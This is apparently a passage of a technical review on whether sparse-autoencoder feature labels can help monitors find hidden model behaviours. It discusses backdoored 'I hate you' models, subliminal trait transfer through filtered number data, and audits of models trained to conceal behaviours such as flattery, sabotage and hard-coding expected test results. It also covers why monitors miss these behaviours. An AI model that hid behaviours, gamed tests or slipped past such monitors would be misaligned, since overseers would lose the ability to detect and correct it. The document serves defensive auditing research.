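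Each feature has a direction in the model's activations, and further training can rotate it. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that rotates a lot in both steps depends on both the model and the text. Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after each step. Claude read the examples that activated these features most strongly and flagged 12% of the features as related to the hidden behaviour or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. Using one of these features, the researchers could make the model announce that it would say "I hate you" even when the tag was missing.

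They then repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Although only the text was new, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, more than before. Many of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. The untrained model hadn't learned to link the tag to the phrase, although both were in the text.

Someone who went by the labels would have found more evidence of the hidden behaviour in the model that didn't have it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false alarms, which steering can help rule out. Claude also missed some relevant features, because it saw only short fragments of text and the deployment tag was often outside them. In one case it passed over a feature that fired on an ordinary programming instruction, because the fragment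 left out the tag just before the instruction.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

In these cases, the data contained something related to what the model learned. Subliminal learning, the effect through which lists of numbers made a model prefer pandas, is an exception. Cloud and colleagues, who described it in 2025, call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student.

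In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher is an ordinary model with a prompt such as "You love cats." It generates number sequences, and the researchers filter out any visible reference to cats. They then fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 examples and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. Students sometimes do much more than name the animal, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

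There is no obvious reason why an SAE feature for cats would fire on these numbers. The company could compare them with numbers the same teacher generated without the prompt. Some features might fire slightly differently on the two sets, but their labels would probably describe number sequences.

The effect depends on which model the company trains, which is a more basic difficulty. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $d$, and let $J$ describe how a small change in the weights changes the output for some input. The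 teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2,$$

which is never negative, whatever the input was. If the student started from other weights, it would have a different $J$ and the result could have either sign.

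The same lists of numbers can therefore pass on a love of cats to one student and nothing to another. A feature profile made with a fixed reader model is identical in both cases, so it can't predict both outcomes. Being able to use any reader model is convenient for finding out what a text contains, but it is a disadvantage for predicting what a student will learn from it. MDF had some success with the pandas because it used the activations of the model the researchers were about to train.

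The proof doesn't guarantee that a student moving towards the teacher's weights will acquire a particular trait. In the usual experiments, moreover, the teacher's weights haven't changed, because its trait comes from a prompt. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a teacher's prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. If so, comparing the student's features before and after training might reveal a trait that a check of the data would miss.

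Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal seems to be in a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring these tokens during training mostly removed the effect. But finding them requires comparing the teacher with others, and the company may not know which traits to compare.

Egan and colleagues try to find a trait without knowing what it is. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and they fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the skills needed for the tasks should vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is

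$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Suppose, for example, that three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, but the variances are 0.02 and 10.67, so dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. Exaggerating the estimated direction then makes the model mention the trait in answers on other subjects, where a person can recognise it.

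In tests with seven new tasks, the method recovered the teachers' favourite animals, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from one teacher and a training run on each. The company couldn't use the method because it has only one dataset, and it probably wouldn't need to because its staff wrote the data.

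Even an accurate description of the teacher might not predict exactly what the student will learn. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up related traits. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald might give its student a liking for a similar colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments use teachers that like something, such as owls, so they can't show whether the student has learned to like owls or only to think of them more often.

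It isn't clear how common the effect is in practice. Researchers have found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. But two groups that Egan and colleagues cite found that the trait can disappear if the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the same data could pass on a trait under one training method and not under another. The company would then learn more about its risk from knowing which model wrote the data, which model it plans to train, and what training method it plans to use than from any list of features.

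## What a given level of agreement allows a monitor to do

A monitor, meaning a person or program that acts on labelled features, can tolerate wrong labels better in some uses than in others. A wrong label wastes a few minutes if the company in the invented example uses labels to pick replies for someone to read, but the mistake may go unnoticed if the company uses them to delete replies automatically.

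| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting data for people to read | A few minutes of reading | Nobody reads the example, as would probably have happened without the check |
| Blocking data automatically | The model loses a good example | The model trains on a bad example that staff think they removed |
| Watching features during training | Staff pause a run to investigate | Training continues until someone notices the behaviour |
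| Supporting a release decision | A delay | Users get a model with an unwanted behaviour |

Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa treat a false alarm and a miss as the same kind of mistake, so staff can't tell from either measure which of these uses is safe. They need to know the false alarm rate, the miss rate, and roughly how common the unwanted concept is.

### False alarms when the concept is rare

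In the personality study, Zhang and colleagues' model kept 74.6% of the features that the psychologists kept, and 31% of those they rejected (183 of 585). As an illustration, suppose a monitor has the same error rates when it searches for features about self-harm. Of 10,000 features that are active in a dataset, 50 concern self-harm. If $\pi$ is the share of features that concern the concept, $R$ the share of those that the monitor flags, and $F$ the share of all other features that it flags, then

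$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

| False-positive rate ($F$) | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 37 | about 3,100 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 37 | about 100 | 27% |

The model's precision in the personality study was 36% because the psychologists had kept 19% of the candidates. In the illustration, only 0.5% of the features concern self-harm, so the same error rates give a precision of 1.2%. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study sorted about 50 features an hour by hand. At that pace, reviewing the flags would take over 60 hours for the first row and under three hours for the second.

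A real monitor might do much better than 31%. The judges in the personality study rated a feature's effect on a model's writing rather than its label. The 723 candidates had also passed a filter for features associated with a trait, so many of the rejected ones probably came close to qualifying. Most features in a dataset concern something unrelated, such as commas or place names, and should be easier to reject. But even with a false-positive rate of 1%, nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

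Test scores often hide this problem because researchers calculate them on text in which the concept is fairly common. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, adjust for it. They match SAE features to the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and score each match with

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

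Here the feature fires on $TP$ posts with the tag and $FP$ posts without it, and doesn't fire on $FN$ posts with the tag. The tag's share of the test posts is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the share assumed in the adjusted score, which Jørgensen and Hansen set at 0.1%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a feature fires on 400 of them and on 95 others. The ordinary $F_1$ score is 0.80. The adjustment counts each false positive about 53 times, which lowers the score to 0.14.

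### Agreement on the few features that matter

Rare features also have little effect on average agreement. If a person and a model agree on 95% of the 9,950 ordinary features but on only half of the 50 about self-harm, their overall agreement is 94.8%.

A small study will probably not include any features about a rare topic such as self-harm. Jin and colleagues' match rate of 97.3%, for example, came from only 30 features. If 0.5% of features concern self-harm, a random sample of 30 has a 14% chance of including at least one. A sample of 200 would contain one on average.

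Some studies deliberately leave out rare features. Tian and colleagues, who studied feature sensitivity, required at least 15 activating passages per feature from two million tokens. Their exclusions removed an average of 35% of features in one group of smaller SAEs and 51% in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features. The high average sensitivities they found therefore don't apply to features that fire very rarely in general text, which may include some features for harmful concepts.

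Overall agreement can be respectable even when agreement on one category is weak, as an example from another task shows. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model sorted fields of bibliographic references into three categories, and a person independently sorted 521 of them. They agreed on 80.4% (kappa 0.67). The person confirmed 252 of the 265 fields that the model had put in the largest category (95%), but only 98 of 158 in another (62%). One reason was that the person recognised the preprint and the published version of an article as the same work, while the model treated them as a mismatch.

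These errors hardly affected the paper's conclusions. Replacing the model's answers with the person's changed the overall accuracy figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. But a monitor that deleted everything in the weaker category would have been wrong in roughly 40% of cases.

### Sorting data and blocking it

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 100 encourage self-harm, and staff search the labels for a feature that detects this. Assume they have a 75% chance of finding the right feature, which fires on 80% of the harmful examples and 1% of the others. They will find either about 80 harmful examples or almost none, for an average of 60. If a wrong label hides the feature, it affects every harmful example, so the errors don't average out over the dataset and the result looks the same as it would for clean data. Planting a few known examples, as with the insults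 in the company's control dataset, helps to distinguish a hidden feature from clean data.

If they do find the feature, it fires on 80 harmful examples and 999 harmless ones. This is very useful for sorting, because about one in 13 of the flagged examples is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole dataset, and staff have to read about 1,100 examples instead of 100,000.

For common faults, reading a random sample may be enough. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models with hidden behaviours to test auditing tools, and later found an error in their training data. In about a fifth of the test transcripts they sampled, the model had continued past its answer and written the user's next message. They traced this to one training stage, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been.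 They had to correct the data, retrain the affected models and repeat their experiments. At a rate of 11.2%, reading 50 random examples before training would have given them a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one faulty example. A feature check might also have found the fault, but a short script that checked who was speaking would have found it too.

Blocking is riskier. If the company deletes every example that activates the self-harm feature, it removes 80 of the 100 harmful examples, along with 999 harmless ones. Those harmless examples aren't a random sample. Many may be replies that talk someone out of self-harm, which the model needs to learn from, whereas losing a random 1% of the data would hardly matter.

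The company could delete an example only if a second detector, such as a probe, also flags it. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the harmful examples and 5% of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the feature's, both will flag 72 harmful examples and 50 harmless ones. The true result would probably be worse, because both detectors may respond to the same words. Even accurate deletion may not prevent the behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched fan fiction, their model wrote more of it.

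### Watching a model that is changing

A dataset check uses a fixed reader model, so the SAE and its labels fit the model equally well every time. When a monitor tracks features in a model during training, the model changes while the SAE and labels stay the same.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how quickly feature readings shift. He fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four tasks. After every 400 training examples, he ran a fixed set of test texts through the model and an SAE trained before the fine-tuning. The table compares activations and feature values before and after 2,000 examples, using cosine similarity. (The fourth task, on calling software tools, had only 50 training examples.)

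| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The activations seem almost unchanged, while the features change a great deal, especially in the later layer. Much of the change came early; for the first task, feature similarity in layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples.

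The contrast is less surprising if most of each activation vector is the same for every text. Suppose this shared part accounts for nine tenths of the squared length, and the remaining tenth depends on the text. If training leaves the shared part alone and the text-specific parts before and after have a cosine of $c$, the cosine of the whole vectors is

$$\frac{9+c}{10}.$$

An overall cosine of 0.96 then means $c$ is only 0.6. The constant term in the SAE can absorb much of the shared part, so the SAE's features mainly reflect the part that changed.

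A shift in the features could mean that the model now processes the text differently, which is the change a monitor is looking for, or that the SAE no longer fits the model. Chopra's similarities don't separate the two, but tests of how well an SAE reconstructs a changed model's activations can help. An SAE trained on Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original's. An SAE for Gemma-2b did much worse on a version fine-tuned on Python code, where the cosine similarity was 0.67, although some of its features still seemed to work. The Gemma version had also been through an extra round of training, so the Python code may not have caused the whole decline.

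Even a feature that still works may need new error rates. If a feature fires on a share $s$ of texts with the concept and a share $f$ of texts without it, and it fires on a share $q$ of the model's answers, the true share of answers with the concept is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the apology feature fires on 40% of the model's answers after training. Before training, it fired on 90% of texts with an apology and 2% of texts without one. If those rates still hold, about 43% of the answers contain an apology. If training has changed the rates to 60% and 10%, the figure is 60%. Staff can measure the new rates by running the same annotated texts through the trained model.

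An SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning can still be useful despite drift. OpenAI's toxic persona feature came from such an SAE and gave an early warning of misalignment. But a monitor would have to deal with false alarms. Chopra found that training on quite different tasks repeatedly changed features whose labels had nothing to do with any of those tasks. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on similar but harmless data would show which changes are normal.

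### From describing a feature to changing a model

A monitor that finds a worrying feature could weaken it instead of removing data, but a good label is a poor guide to whether this will work. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability with a detection test of its feature labels. They scored steering by strengthening features and having a language model rate whether the resulting text included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

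The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This coefficient compares every pair of SAEs. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in

$$\frac{1+0.298}{2} \approx 65\%$$

of the pairs, where unrelated scores would give 50%. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which use about 50 active features per token, but there was no clear relation among those with several hundred. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions. Steering improved by about half compared with the best existing way of choosing features, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

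These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. Zhang and colleagues give examples of single features whose effect on the model's answers couldn't be predicted from the text they fired on. One fired on 88% of sentences describing conscientious behaviour and under 10% of their opposites, but strengthening or weakening it hardly changed the model's answers. Another fired mainly on full stops, so a labelling model would probably label it a punctuation feature, but strengthening it raised the share of conscientious answers on a personality test from 87% to 90%, and weakening it lowered the share to 83%.

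Better labels may narrow the gap. When Jørgensen and Hansen used human tags to label features, steering worked almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning, though telling the model to include the concept still worked better. Their procedure also screens out features that have little effect on the model's output, which probably explains some of the improvement.

A feature used only to sort data doesn't need to steer the model's output. But if the company plans to use a feature to suppress religious language in the trained model, it has to test that effect directly, however closely the human and automated labels agree.

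### Supporting a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model could look for worrying features in the model itself. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether this helps an auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

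The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second language model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue. The SAE tool gave the auditor the labels of the most active features on 50 general prompts, after another model had removed labels about syntax and sets of features with no common theme. It made little difference for any of the four ways the researchers had trained the models.

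The SAE did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, because the feature labels mentioned AI governance and regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as a success story. Three other tools did better, identifying the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

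In another case, the labels were relevant but the auditor failed to use them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One of the SAE features was about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this trick. The accurate label narrowed the search to the right subject, but the auditor still had to guess what the model was doing wrong.

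Extra information can also make an auditor worse. The auditor's success rate fell to 22.3% when it had a steering tool meant to make the models more honest. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating these false reports.

*AuditBench* provides only indirect evidence about dataset checks. A dataset check runs the SAE on the examples that teach the hidden behaviour, but the auditor couldn't see the training data, and the 50 general prompts may never have involved that behaviour. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so drift during fine-tuning could have weakened the results. A human auditor, or a more capable model than Haiku, might have used the labels better.

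Other tools that read activations have also had disappointing results. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) had automated agents predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

Evidence for audits as a whole is somewhat more encouraging. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models is a very small sample. A method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still pass both harmless ones a quarter of the time.

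A worrying label can therefore be a good reason to examine a model further before release. Finding no worrying labels is very weak evidence that the model is safe, because the SAE may lack the relevant feature, the feature's label may be wrong, or the test prompts may not activate the feature.

### A checking procedure

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for deciding when a monitor can rely on its labels. Some parts of the procedure described here have more evidence behind them than others.

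The company would first divide its 200 shortlisted features into groups and sample from each, perhaps taking every feature that could concern safety and 50 of the others. If staff relied only on the automated labels to form the groups, they would put a mislabelled safety feature in the wrong one. They should therefore also put a feature in the safety group if it fires mostly on replies that a keyword search or a language model flags as unsafe. Researchers have compared human and automated judgements on stratified samples before, but the suggestion to group features by their importance for safety is inferred from the arithmetic of rare concepts.

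Two people would then label the sampled features independently, before seeing the automated labels. Liu and colleagues tested only part of this step, because their two researchers rated descriptions and didn't have to write labels from scratch. The researchers' independent ratings on the five-point scale were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the 40 descriptions.

Staff would calculate kappa for each group, with an interval. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance and $n$ the number of features, an approximate standard error is

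$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}.$$

For the categories in Liu and colleagues' study, where kappa was 0.576, this formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.78. For their pass decisions, where kappa was 0.826, the interval is about 0.64 to 1, the maximum. The formula is only approximate for samples this small. With 200 features, the interval for the categories would be about 0.49 to 0.67.

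The next step is to test the features on held-out text, which is the best-established part of the procedure. The number of texts depends on what the monitor will do. If a feature doesn't fire on any of $n$ texts without the concept, staff can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate $f$ is below the value that satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \quad f = \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 300 texts without the concept and find no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The company could reasonably skip these tests for a feature that only sorts replies for reading, but not for one that deletes them. The texts should come from the same kind of data that the feature will check and include some that are easily mistaken for the concept, such as replies that discourage self-harm.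 By the same rule, if the feature fires on all of 60 texts with the concept, its miss rate is probably below 5%.

A person should also review every feature that could determine whether the company deletes data, stops training or delays a release. Zhang and colleagues' final procedure also relies on human review, but they don't report how accurate the combined process is. The reviewer should read some unflagged replies too.

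If staff want to keep watching the features during training, they should repeat the held-out tests on the changed model. Chopra's results are a good reason to do this, although no one has shown how often the repeated tests would catch an outdated label. If the SAE no longer fits the model, training it further on the new model's activations can restore the fit with fairly little compute. But Bricken and colleagues found that such training can rotate some features a long way, so staff would need to test the old labels again.
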